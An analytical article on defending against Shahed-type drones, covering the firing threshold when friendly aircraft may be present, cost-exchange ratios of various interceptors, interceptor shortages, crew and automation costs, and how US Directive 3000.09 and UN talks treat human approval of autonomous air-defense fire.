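In February 2024 the German frigate *Hessen* fired two missiles at a drone over the Red Sea that its crew could not identify. Both missed because of a technical error, and the drone turned out to be American, according to The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Shoots Down F/A-18 Fighter in Friendly Fire Incident*. Like the crew of the *Gettysburg*, the *Hessen*'s crew mistakenly fired on a friendly aircraft, but this one had nobody aboard.

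The difference changes how sure a defender needs to be. Let *H* be the harm a hostile drone does if it gets through, *F* the harm of hitting a friend, and *p* the probability that the target is hostile. Firing is the better choice when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *H*).

If hitting a friendly jet with two people aboard is 100 times as bad as letting one Shahed through, the defender should be more than 99 percent sure a target is hostile before firing. If the only friendly objects in the area are interceptor drones, each worth a tenth of the damage a Shahed does, 9 percent is enough. In that case, waiting for a better look does more harm than occasionally firing on the wrong target.

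The mix of friendly and hostile traffic matters as much as the stakes. At the same error rate of 1 in 1,000, Iraq's 41,000 friendly flights and nine missiles would produce 41 false alarms, and only 9 of the software's 50 warnings, or 18 percent, would be genuine. If Russia sent 500 drones a night and Ukraine flew 50 sorties, the same software would raise a false alarm about once in 20 nights. Crews would have far more reason to trust its warnings in Ukraine than in Iraq, which is why the Patriot crews' habits were so dangerous in Iraq.

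Commanders can reduce the risk to crewed aircraft by keeping them out of certain areas and altitudes for part of the night. Empty land or sea underneath limits the harm from falling debris. The choice of weapon can also limit which aircraft are at risk. An interceptor drone that flies at 300 km/h with a one-kilogram warhead cannot chase down a fighter, though it could hit a helicopter.

Jet-powered Shaheds weaken these protections. They fly as fast as some crewed aircraft, so speed alone no longer distinguishes a drone from a plane. Any interceptor fast enough to catch one could also catch a helicopter or a slow transport. Ukraine also relies heavily on F-16s to stop these drones, which puts pilots in the same airspace as the drones and the ground fire aimed at them.

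## What does the defense cost?

Stopping one Shahed costs a few thousand dollars with an interceptor drone and several million with a Patriot missile. Ukraine's interceptor drones are cheaper than the propeller-driven Shaheds they destroy. The Gulf states had few cheap weapons when Iran attacked in 2026, and by one estimate the United Arab Emirates (UAE) at first spent $20 to $28 shooting down drones for each dollar Iran spent on them. Running short of missiles that can stop ballistic missiles is a harder problem than the expense, because factories will need years to replace the ones fired in 2026. Automation can reduce the need for pilots and save some interceptors, but removing the officer who approves the shots would save very little money.

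### The price of a Shahed

Estimates of what a Shahed-136 costs run from $4,000 to $375,000, partly because they measure different things. The highest are sale prices. According to files that hackers say they stole from an Iranian front company, Iran asked Russia for $375,000 per drone and settled for $193,000 each in an order of 6,000. That price probably included the technology to build them in Russia. The files also projected a cost of $48,800 per drone once Russia made nearly everything itself. In *What Does A Shahed-136 Really Cost?*, The War Zone could not confirm that the files were genuine but thought about $50,000 realistic. Khomenko, in *From $300K to $70K*, cites Ukrainian intelligence for a Russian cost of about $70,000 in 2025.

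The often-quoted $20,000 looks too low for a Russian drone, since a Chinese company was advertising the engine alone for $13,580. Iran may pay much less. Phenomenal World's *Drones Like Bicycles* (2026) cites an academic in Tehran who gives the cost as 6 billion rials, or about $4,000. As a check, the article compares two similar tractors, which cost about $7,000 to build in Iran and about $35,000 in the United States. It then divides the $35,000 cost of LUCAS, an American copy of the Shahed, by the same ratio of five and gets $7,000 for the Iranian original.

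The two low figures are closer than they look because the rial fell between the two estimates. At the exchange rate used in the tractor comparison, 6 billion rials is about $6,200. But one figure comes from a single unnamed person, and a tractor is only a rough guide to the cost of a drone. Together, the figures give good reason to doubt that Iran pays as much as an American factory, but they are too weak to establish an exact price.

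Decoys cost $2,000 to $3,000. There are no reliable dollar prices for the jet-powered models, but UNN's *Jet-powered "Geran-4" proved to be more expensive* reports that the Geran-4 needs more expensive parts and a reinforced fuselage that is harder to mass-produce. It also flies only 450 kilometres, less than half the range of the propeller-driven model. Despite these drawbacks, Russia was building about 3,000 Geran-4s and Geran-5s a month by August 2026, according to *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors* (Aris, 2026).

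### The cost of each drone stopped

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop a weapon, divided by what the attacker spent on it. A missed shot costs as much as a hit, so misses raise the ratio. Suppose each shot costs *C* and succeeds with probability *p*, and the attacking drone costs *A*. A crew that fires once, checks the result and fires again only after a miss has a ratio of

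*C* / (*p* × *A*).

A crew that always fires two at once has a ratio of

2*C* / ([1 − (1 − *p*)²] × *A*).

The number of interceptors fired at each missile varies. Popular Information's *Iran War cost methodology* cites reports of 361 interceptors for 339 Iranian missiles in the June 2025 war, or about 1.1 each. American forces used 30 Patriots to shoot down 13 missiles over Al Udeid that month, and averaged two interceptors for each Houthi missile in 2024 and 2025. Firing interceptors one at a time takes longer, and a saturation attack may not leave time for it.

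Prices for the cheaper weapons come mostly from manufacturers and the press. The Sting costs $2,100 according to DroneXL (2026) and $2,000 to $4,000 according to *What cost-effective options do Gulf states have to counter the drone menace?* (Arab News, 2026), which also lists the Merops at $10,000 to $15,000 and the Coyote at $125,000.

CSIS's *Last Rounds?* (April 2026) lists the Sidewinder, a short-range air-to-air missile, at $447,000 and the longer-range AMRAAM at $1.03 million. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) puts a Patriot interceptor at about $4 million, according to ABC News' *Iran war costs $38 billion as CBO warns of higher inflation* (2026). Calcalist's *99% interception success rate* gives two figures for a David's Sling interceptor, $700,000 and $1 million.

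The table uses CSIS's figure of $35,000 for the Shahed. For interceptor drones, it uses the average success rate President Zelensky gave, 68 percent. The 80 percent success rate for all other weapons is an assumption.

| Weapon | Price | Ratio, one at a time | Ratio, two at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sting | $3,000 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Merops | $12,500 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Coyote | $125,000 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
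| Sidewinder | $447,000 | 16 | 27 |
| David's Sling | $1 million | 36 | 60 |
| AMRAAM | $1.03 million | 37 | 61 |
| Patriot | $4 million | 143 | 238 |

The choice of weapon affects the cost ratio far more than misses do. Moving from a Sting to a Sidewinder raises the ratio more than a hundredfold, while firing in pairs less than doubles it. If a Shahed costs $70,000, every ratio in the table halves. If it costs $7,000, every ratio is five times as high, and a Merops would cost 2.6 times as much as the drone it stops. At $4,000, even the Sting would cost slightly more than its target. Decoys also help the attacker by lowering the average cost of a target. If Russia sends 40 decoys with every 60 Gerans, that average falls to about $22,000 and all the ratios rise by about 60 percent.

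Guided rockets fall between interceptor drones and missiles in cost. The American APKWS is an ordinary helicopter rocket with a laser seeker added, and CSIS classes it as a low-cost weapon. At an 80 percent success rate, a rocket priced below $28,000 would cost less per drone stopped than a Shahed does.

Lasers and guns have the lowest ratios. A shot from Israel's Iron Beam laser reportedly costs about $3.50. *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems Technologies* (2026), a preprint, estimates less than $500 per engagement for lasers and microwave weapons and less than $2,000 for guns. But the price per shot excludes the price of the weapon. If a laser costs $10 million and stops 100 drones before it wears out, the weapon alone costs $100,000 per drone stopped. A laser also has to hold its beam on a drone for tens of seconds, according to CBO's *Options to Counter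 Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. If it needs 20 seconds and has a range of three kilometres, it can stop two propeller-driven Shaheds as they approach, or one jet-powered Shahed flying at 500 km/h. Rain, fog and dust also weaken the beam.

Fighters cost money to fly as well as to arm. Republic World's *How Much Did Israel Have to Pay for its '99.9%' Interception* (2024) gives a flying cost of about $40,000 an hour for an American F-35. If a jet at that price flies for three hours and shoots down four drones, the flight adds $30,000 to the cost of each interception, nearly the price of a Shahed.

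Russia's jet-powered drones move Ukraine from the top of the table toward the middle. At the Sting's price, stopping 3,500 propeller-driven drones in a month costs about $15 million. If F-16s stopped 1,100 jet-powered drones in October 2026, as their commander's figures imply, and used one Sidewinder on each, the missiles cost about $490 million. The actual cost was probably lower, because F-16s also use their cannons. But even if a Geran-4 costs $150,000, stopping it with Sidewinders costs almost four times as much.

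### The bill for April 2024

Within about a day of Iran's attack, two Israelis estimated the cost of stopping it. Yehoshua Kalisky, a researcher at the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, put it at 2.1 billion shekels, a little over $550 million. Reem Aminoach, a former financial adviser to the military's chief of staff, said 4 to 5 billion shekels, or $1.08 billion to $1.35 billion. Aminoach counted interceptors and aircraft sorties but not damage on the ground, according to The New Arab's *Israel's defence against Iran missile, drone attack 'cost over $1bn'*. Neither figure includes what the United States, Britain, France and Jordan spent, although their forces stopped many of the weapons.

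Arrow interceptors must account for most of the cost. Aminoach priced an Arrow at $3.5 million, but Calcalist also gives $1.5 million. Israeli crews launch two at each target. If they fired only at the 55 to 65 missiles that threatened Israel, the Arrows cost $385 million to $455 million at the higher price, which leaves about $100 million to $165 million of Kalisky's total for everything else. If they fired at all 110 to 130 missiles, the Arrows cost $770 million to $910 million, which is closer to Aminoach's total. About half the missiles apparently failed on their own, so Kalisky's lower estimate is more likely. At $1.5 million per Arrow, even that estimate looks high.

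Iran probably spent $130 million to $250 million, not counting its 30 cruise missiles. That assumes $1 million to $2 million for each of about 120 ballistic missiles and $6 million for all 170 drones. Israel therefore spent 2 to 11 times as much. The New Arab's figure of about $100,000 per ballistic missile seems too low for a weapon that carries half a tonne of explosive more than 1,000 kilometres.

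### The Red Sea and the Gulf

American warships fired about 240 air-defense missiles in the Red Sea. If all of them had been SM-6s, which CBO prices at about $4 million each, they would have cost about $960 million. Older models are cheaper, but an SM-3, which stops ballistic missiles in space, costs about $28 million, so a total near or above $1 billion is plausible. The United States also reportedly used $1 billion of munitions in one month against the Houthis (Middle East Eye, *Iranian drones cost a fraction of air defences*, 2026). That figure must include bombs and missiles aimed at Yemen.

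The ships fired many of their missiles at Houthi missiles, and aircraft probably shot down most of the 480 drones that American forces destroyed. It would therefore be wrong to divide $1 billion by the price of those drones, which would give a ratio of about 60.

The best-known cost figure from the Gulf needs the same care because it covers only drones. Kelly Grieco, an air power specialist at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, estimated that the UAE spent $20 to $28 for every dollar Iran spent on drones during the first weekend of the war, when the UAE counted 541 drones and 165 ballistic missiles. At her assumed price of $20,000 to $50,000 each, the drones cost Iran $11 million to $27 million, about 7 percent of the $177 million to $360 million it spent attacking the UAE that weekend. Including the missiles, she estimated that the UAE spent $1.45 billion to $2.28 billion, five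 to ten times what Iran spent.

Grieco's drone ratio relies on assumed prices because the UAE has not published what it fired. At $35,000 per Shahed, the ratio implies that the defense spent $700,000 to $980,000 per drone, which is the price range of air-to-air missiles. CSIS thinks Gulf states may have fired some Patriots at drones in the early days. If they had fired a Patriot at one drone in five, those missiles alone would have cost an average of $800,000 per drone, so her estimate could include few Patriot shots at drones. CSIS also reports that helicopters and jets shot down many drones with guns, which would lower the ratio.

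### What the ratio leaves out

A low ratio of interceptor cost to drone cost doesn't make a defense good, because it leaves out the damage done by the drones that get through. Suppose Russia sends 100 Shaheds worth $3.5 million, and Ukraine stops 90 of them with Stings for about $400,000. If three-quarters of the remaining ten hit something, as Welsch estimated for unstopped drones in May 2026, and an average hit does $5 million of damage, Ukraine loses $37.5 million. The interceptors make up about 1 percent of Ukraine's total cost. Stopping five more drones would save almost $19 million, so Ukraine would come out ahead by paying anything under $3.75 million to stop each one.

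By that reasoning, a $1 million AMRAAM is worth firing when nothing cheaper can reach the drone. CSIS agrees that firing one is better than letting the drone through, but warns that this is not a long-term solution. The missile is not worth its cost when the drone is heading for an empty field, which is why Israel often lets missiles land in open areas.

Dollar costs also understate how many drones Iran can build. *Drones Like Bicycles* argues that a Shahed takes about as much labor and material as a basic tractor, and one Iranian company makes 35,000 tractors a year. The defender, meanwhile, can buy only as many interceptors as factories produce. Lockheed Martin makes about 600 of the newest Patriot missiles a year. Russia launched 242 drones a day in May 2026, so if Ukraine received all 600 missiles and fired one at each drone, they would last less than three days. Patriots therefore could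 not defend Ukraine against Shaheds even if they were free. Ukraine's interceptor drones can, because its factories were already delivering nearly 950 of them a day in December 2025.

### The Patriot shortage

By August 2026, American forces had reportedly fired about 1,700 Patriots, 200 THAAD interceptors and 150 of the Navy's Standard Missiles in the war with Iran, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran* (2026). A THAAD interceptor costs about $12 million and stops ballistic missiles at a greater height than a Patriot does. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that replacing the missile-defense interceptors would cost $13.1 billion and would take at least five years for some of them.

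According to a CSIS analysis reported in Army Times' *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges, experts say* (2026), about 65 percent of the American Patriot missile stock was gone by late July, leaving fewer than 1,000. At 600 missiles a year, with about half going to allies, replacing 1,700 would take between five and six years. Lockheed plans to reach 2,000 a year by 2030. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* gives a slightly more optimistic estimate of three years or more to rebuild Patriot stocks.

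American forces used their Patriots mostly against Iran's ballistic missiles and rarely against cheap drones. The United States and its partners intercepted more than 1,500 of the missiles and more than 6,000 drones. At $35,000 each, the drones would have cost about $210 million.

The shortage soon affected Ukraine. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVI* (Welsch, 2026) reports that Ukraine's interception rate against ballistic missiles fell to 17 percent in April 2026, from an average of 37 percent in the first three months of the year, while its rate against drones held at 89 percent. Russia fired 48 ballistic missiles that month, so Ukraine stopped about eight. At the earlier rate it would have stopped about 18. Welsch thinks the likely cause is the heavy use of Patriot interceptors in the Iran war. One month is a small sample, but the low rate returned in the summer. Ukraine had received just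 over 600 Patriots during the whole war with Russia, about a third of what American forces fired at Iran in five months.

A shortage lowers the interception rate even before the launchers are empty. In *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, Park expects the United States and its partners to take more risks with interceptors as stocks shrink. For example, crews might fire one interceptor at each ballistic missile instead of two. If each interceptor succeeds 60 percent of the time, firing one lets through 40 percent of the missiles, compared with 16 percent when firing two.

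### The cost in crews

CBO's July 2026 estimate is the clearest official price for a complete defense, though it covers drones smaller than the Shahed. The estimate is for a hypothetical American base five miles square, with four radars, 12 systems that detect and jam radio links, four interceptor launchers, 16 handheld jammers and command software. Equipping the base would cost $74 million, plus $5 million a year for support. For 100 bases, the cost would be $7.4 billion, plus $500 million a year. The services would have to replace the equipment every four or five years.

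The estimate covers drones less than 10 feet long, which excludes the Shahed, at about 11 and a half feet. Most of the equipment jams a pilot's radio link, so it is useless against a Shahed flying a preset route. CBO also warns that a large enough attack could overwhelm this defense.

CBO's estimate excludes the cost of the people who would operate the equipment, because it expects the services to use soldiers they already have. If the Army added a company of 66 soldiers to cover three shifts, it would pay another $6.6 million a year per base, at $100,000 per soldier. With the purchase price spread over four or five years, the full cost would be $26 million to $30 million a year per base, about a quarter of it for the crew.

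The labor cost per drone depends on how often the drones come. The company costs about $18,000 a day. If a base stops one drone a day, labor costs about $18,000 per drone, which is more than a Merops. If it stops 20 a day, labor costs about $900 per drone. Ukraine's crews are busier than American ones and are paid less, but Ukraine has fewer soldiers to spare, so a pilot's time is worth more to it than the pilot's pay.

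### What automation saves

Automating the flight saves labor. If one operator could do the work of two, and half of the 66 soldiers were operators, the base would need about 17 fewer people and save $1.7 million a year. For Ukraine, the larger benefit would be needing fewer pilots, because it cannot train them fast enough.

Automation could also reduce misses, though this would save little money with interceptor drones. A Sting costs $3,000 and succeeds 68 percent of the time, so each drone stopped costs about $4,400. MaXon's self-flying interceptor costs $3,500, according to Defence Blog, so it would need to succeed 79 percent of the time to match that. At 95 percent, it would save about $700 per drone stopped, or $3.6 million in a month with 5,000 interceptions. The saving is much larger with expensive missiles. Under the table's assumptions, a crew that can check whether the first Patriot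 hit before firing a second spends $3.3 million less per target than one that always fires two. Better sensors and software that quickly judges whether a missile has hit would let crews do this more often. An officer can approve the target once and let the crew fire as many times as it takes.

Removing human approval of targets would save little. If one person in each of the three shifts does nothing but approve targets, cutting those jobs saves the base about $300,000 a year, roughly 1 percent of its annual cost. If someone still has to supervise the system, the base saves nothing.

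Automatic firing could be worth more than the salaries it saves if human approval is slow enough to let drones through. But adding a second approving officer to every shift also costs $300,000 a year, and stopping one extra drone in the example above is worth $3.75 million. A commander who has the people should therefore add officers before removing them. A ship or a small outpost may have no one to add, and there automatic firing saves bunks and training more than money. If a mistake in automatic firing led to the loss of one $60 million fighter, it would cancel two years of savings at 100 bases.

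## What forms can human approval take, and what do the rules require?

A commander can approve a single shot, an attack on a group of drones, or all firing within a zone for a whole night. The broader the approval, the less anyone knows beforehand about what the weapon will hit. American policy permits all three, and even weapons that fire without supervision. Senior officials must review most weapons that pick their own targets, but supervised systems that defend staffed sites and crewed ships against saturation attacks are exempt. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 the countries discussing them at the United Nations could not agree to start negotiating one.

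### From one drone to a whole zone

In the tightest form, an officer approves each engagement, as in the earlier power station example. The officer knows more about each drone before the shot than anyone does in the looser forms, but may still know only what the radar shows.

Two people can share this decision, which helps most when they know different things. In Ukraine, the officer at the command post knows where friendly aircraft are, while the commander of the mobile fire group can see the drone. A second officer looking at the same screen adds less, because both are likely to make the same mistake.

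An officer can also approve an attack on a whole group, such as 50 drones that radar shows coming in from the Black Sea. The officer then knows where the group came from and roughly how many drones are in it, but hasn't checked that every object belongs. Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a brigade that sends drones against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the approval still allows the drones to search the area for single tanks.

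The same thing could happen in the air. Suppose half of the 50 drones turn toward another city and drop below the radar for ten minutes. If 25 drones then appear near that city, they are probably the same ones, but no person has confirmed it. A cautious rule would end the approval whenever a track breaks and require a new approval from an officer.

In a looser form of approval, a commander authorizes fire in a zone for a set period in advance. The order might let a gun at the power station fire between midnight and 5 a.m. at anything within three kilometres that flies at 150 to 600 km/h and does not answer an identification query. The gun then fires without further approval unless an operator stops it. The commander knows the rule, the friendly flight plans and what lies under the zone, but nothing about the drones, which may not have taken off yet. A medical helicopter with a dead transponder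 would also fit the rule, and only the operator at the screen would have a chance of noticing it.

Approving a zone and its hours in advance leaves the most room for a shared decision, because nobody has to hurry. An air force officer, a lawyer, an air traffic controller and the manager of the power station could all have to agree. If ten people spend an hour on a rule that then governs 500 engagements, that averages 72 seconds of human time per engagement, about seven times as much as an officer who takes 10 seconds per track. But they spend all of that time on the rule and none on checking whether a particular track is a helicopter.

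A defense can combine both forms of approval. Many people approve the zone and the rules in advance, and one officer then chooses each shot within them. In the Gulf, where defenses have had to wait for national permission to act, neighboring governments could agree beforehand on a strip of sea where any of them may fire, and leave each shot to whichever crew has the best track on the target.

In the loosest form of approval, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active. For example, an interceptor might fly out over the sea, lose its radio link and attack whatever its software recognizes as a Shahed. The person who launched it knows the area, the time limit and how the software performed in tests, and is still responsible for the result.

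### Hold, tight and free

Fire-control orders separately determine how much evidence a defender needs before shooting. A commander sets the weapons control status for an area and a time, and can set it differently for drones, helicopters and airplanes. The table shows how the three orders described earlier would work for a person and for a system that fires on its own.

| Order | A person picks each target | The system fires on its own |
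|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Fires on a direct order or in self-defense | Stays off, except perhaps a last-line gun protecting its own ship |
| Weapons tight | Fires after identifying the drone as hostile | Fires once its software classifies the drone as hostile |
| Weapons free | Fires at anything not identified as friendly | Fires at anything that gives no friendly signal |

An automatic gun under weapons free is the riskiest combination, because the rules allow it to fire on a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. By the earlier calculation about mistakes, the defender should be more than 99 percent sure that a target is hostile if a wrong shot could kill two pilots, which calls for weapons tight or hold. Where only interceptor drones share the airspace, 9 percent is enough, and weapons free is reasonable.

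The form of approval can vary under each order. A commander might declare weapons free against slow objects over the sea but still want an officer to approve every launch to save interceptors.

### Automatic modes on Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

Navies have approved automatic fire in advance, for a zone and a period, for more than forty years. The US Navy put its first operational Phalanx gun on a ship in 1980. A person approves its fire by switching the gun to automatic, and that approval covers the air within about a mile of the ship until someone switches it off.

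Aegis allows finer choices because crews write rules in advance for different kinds of threat, as Paul Scharre describes in *Army of None*. Under some settings, the system prepares an engagement and a person has to order the launch. Under Auto-Special, it launches by itself at anything that meets the rule, though a person can still block the ship's missiles by turning a key, the fire inhibit switch. A captain can therefore require approval for anything that could be an aircraft and let the ship fire automatically at a fast missile just above the waves. The captain and several officers write the rules together, and whoever holds the key can temporarily overrule them all.

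Patriot has two main modes. In semi-automatic mode, the crew orders each engagement. In automatic mode, the battery launches unless the crew intervenes. Crews have to know which mode is in force, because in automatic mode an order to make the launchers ready can lead to a launch, as it did in Iraq in 2003.

Automatic modes do the least harm when the zone is small and contains almost nothing friendly. A Phalanx covers about 8 square kilometres. MaXon's interceptors work within 30 kilometres of the launcher, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres, or 350 times as much. If a commander gave such a launcher the same standing permission that a captain gives a Phalanx, it would cover whole towns and whatever was flying over them.

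### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to be designed so that the people in charge can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, objected that the directive never defines the appropriate level. The American government defended the vagueness in a 2018 paper, arguing that the right level differs between weapons and situations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), human judgment does not require manual control of the weapon, and a person can exercise it by deciding when, where and how to use the weapon.

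Even people inside the Pentagon have misread its directive on autonomous weapons. In 2021 Col. Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human to authorize each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called him "simply wrong". Five years later, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a defense official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". If the official meant that a person chooses every target, the statement does not match the directive, which provides for weapons that choose their own targets.

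Much of the confusion comes from two sets of names for the same arrangements.

| Arrangement | Common label | Term in the directive |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves one drone | Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| A person approves a particular group | Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| The system fires within a zone while a person can stop it | Human on the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous |
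| The system fires within a zone and nobody can stop it | Human out of the loop | Autonomous |

The directive's term "autonomous" covers the last two rows, so a Phalanx in automatic mode counts as an autonomous weapon even if a sailor is standing by to turn it off. MaXon's interceptor would count as semi-autonomous even though it flies itself, because the operator selects the Shahed.

A "specific target group" is a discrete set of targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, not a general class or type of target. An officer who approves engaging the 50 drones now on the screen has therefore selected a group, but one who approves engaging "all Shaheds tonight" has not, even if every Shahed that night is hostile.

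A weapon that selects its own targets normally needs approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development, and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them before fielding. They examine the weapon's design, tests, crew training and legal review, but they don't approve individual shots. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary can waive the whole procedure, and a law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when that happens.

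### The exception for saturation attacks

Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. One exemption covers operator-supervised systems that engage "materiel targets for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". These systems must defend either installations with personnel or platforms, such as ships and vehicles, with personnel on board. The ordinary requirements for testing, legal review, training and human judgment still apply. Weapons outside the exemption can still be submitted for senior review.

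Drone defense could raise borderline cases under each condition. "Materiel" means equipment, so the weapon may not target soldiers on foot. A Shahed clearly qualifies, but so does an aircraft with a pilot, and the word alone would not protect the crew of a jet that the software mistook for a drone. The earlier Department of Defense text, from 2012, barred supervised systems from "selecting humans as targets", which probably left much the same gap.

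Supervision means that an operator can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A cruise missile crosses the last mile in about six seconds, so the operator has little chance of stopping the first shot but can keep the gun from firing at the next object. The operator has a real chance of stopping the first shot at a drone that radar has followed for five minutes.

The defense must also be local, a term the directive does not define. An automatic gun at a power station with a night shift fits these conditions well, and since 2023 the weapon may be located elsewhere and connected through a network. A gun at a pumping station would need the senior review if the station is unstaffed. A whole city probably does not count as an installation, and interceptors patrolling 100 kilometres out to sea probably do not count as its local defense.

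"Time-critical" and "saturation" have no definitions either. Thirty jet drones launched together would qualify as a saturation attack, but two Shaheds arriving 15 minutes apart, like those that militias sent at American bases, hardly would. The three salvos of propeller drones in the Yonaguni war game are arguable, because by the earlier estimate one officer needs only a minute to approve each salvo. The exemption depends on what the attacker attempts, so a raid could qualify even if the officers could keep up with it. Commanders need the senior officials' approval to use an exempted weapon for anything else, so somebody still has to judge which raids count.

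Automatic jammers have a wider exemption. Autonomous systems that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment are exempt from the senior review, and the exemption doesn't require a supervising operator. High-power microwaves might also qualify, although a falling drone can still kill someone.

The 2012 text covered only "manned" installations and the onboard defense of manned platforms. The 2023 text added networked defense and an exemption for supervised systems that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. This exemption does not mention local defense, time-critical attacks or saturation. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, told Breaking Defense that the exemption made it easier to develop an armed robot dog, as long as the robot defends itself against equipment and not people.

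### The revision that was due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that orders the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and reverses several Biden-era oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The Pentagon had 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and must review it every year after that, according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026). In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed commanders' and operators' judgment.

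The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the January 2023 wording is the latest public text. An unpublished revision could exist, because the law requires the secretary to notify only the defense committees of Congress, within 30 days of a change.

In a memo dated 5 November, Hegseth also told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction", as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The memo concerns permission to buy, field and use the weapons, so it doesn't change who approves a shot. But recording delays as a risk may make commanders more willing to delegate approval.

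A Senate committee's draft of the annual defense bill, finished on 10 June, would create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also require that operators can supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system keeps records of how it selected targets. Taken literally, these requirements would rule out the loosest form of human approval, which the directive allows after senior review, but a Phalanx would still comply. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and the Arms Control Association described final passage as uncertain.

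### The Red Cross and the talks in Geneva

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, urged governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict, and any that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the kind of target, on the area, duration and scale of use, and on the setting, such as allowing them only where no civilians are present. It also recommended that a person be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

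A Shahed is the kind of target the ICRC's limits allow, since it has no crew and no civilian use. An automatic gun on a warship in open water could satisfy all the limits. The same gun beside a power station in Kyiv would have trouble meeting the limit on civilians, because its shells and the wreckage of the drones would fall among them. The Pentagon's exception requires personnel at the site, because protecting them is the reason for the haste, but it sets no limit on nearby civilians beyond the ordinary law of war.

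Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A 2023 UN policy paper set 2026 as the target for a binding treaty. In September 2025, 42 states backed the principle of "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement.

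The convention's 128 members met in Geneva in November 2026 and failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the members will continue talking until 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from both the United States and Russia. The agreement leaves open whether any future rules would be binding.

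Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen that month. Afterward, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported. No written statement released after the talks included this. Even if both governments meant it, "involved" could describe an officer who approves each shot or a captain who switches on a Phalanx. If switching on the system is enough, the agreement would change nothing in air defense.

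### A contained exception or a first step?

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande call for much wider autonomy. They argue that a drone that needs a constant link to its operator fails when the enemy cuts the link, and that a typical strike drone in Ukraine takes three to six people to operate. They expect software eventually to run the whole sequence, from detection to the choice of weapon, "on both offense and defense". They want the American military to start experimenting in exercises now, because Russia is already learning from autonomous weapons in combat. They cite massed Shaheds as evidence that war now depends on numbers, but they do not examine whether air defenders have been too slow to approve shots.

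An article in War on the Rocks, a defense site, takes a similar position for a different reason. It argues that the term "loop" wrongly suggests that people oversee weapons continuously, which they do not do even with many conventional ones, and that the judgment that matters comes before anyone deploys the weapon. If that is right, a Phalanx in automatic mode would need no special justification, and neither would an attack drone sent to search for tanks.

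The ICRC's limits are the clearest statement of the opposite view, that autonomy is acceptable only within narrow bounds. Gallego made a more political argument to NOTUS, that taking people out of these decisions makes it easier to kill and so easier to go to war. His argument applies only weakly to shooting down Shaheds, which have nobody aboard, so someone could share his worry and still accept automatic guns around a power station. Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for updating the directive as a Pentagon official under President Biden, falls between the two camps. He trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons and is not very worried about the revision, but he would like Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

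The evidence is mixed on whether the exception will stay contained. Phalanx has been in service since 1980, and automatic fire at sea did not lead navies to let their weapons choose targets freely. But the American exception grew in 2023, and the part about uncrewed vehicles moved away from the original purpose of saving people from attacks too fast for them to respond to. The change was modest, since an operator must still supervise and the target must still be equipment.

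Bondar and Mande's proposal could also tighten the rules for air defense. They want the Pentagon to count software that selects targets and directs weapons as an autonomous weapon in its own right. Command software that assigned interceptors across a region and launched them without human approval would then have to pass the senior review, because it would not count as local defense.

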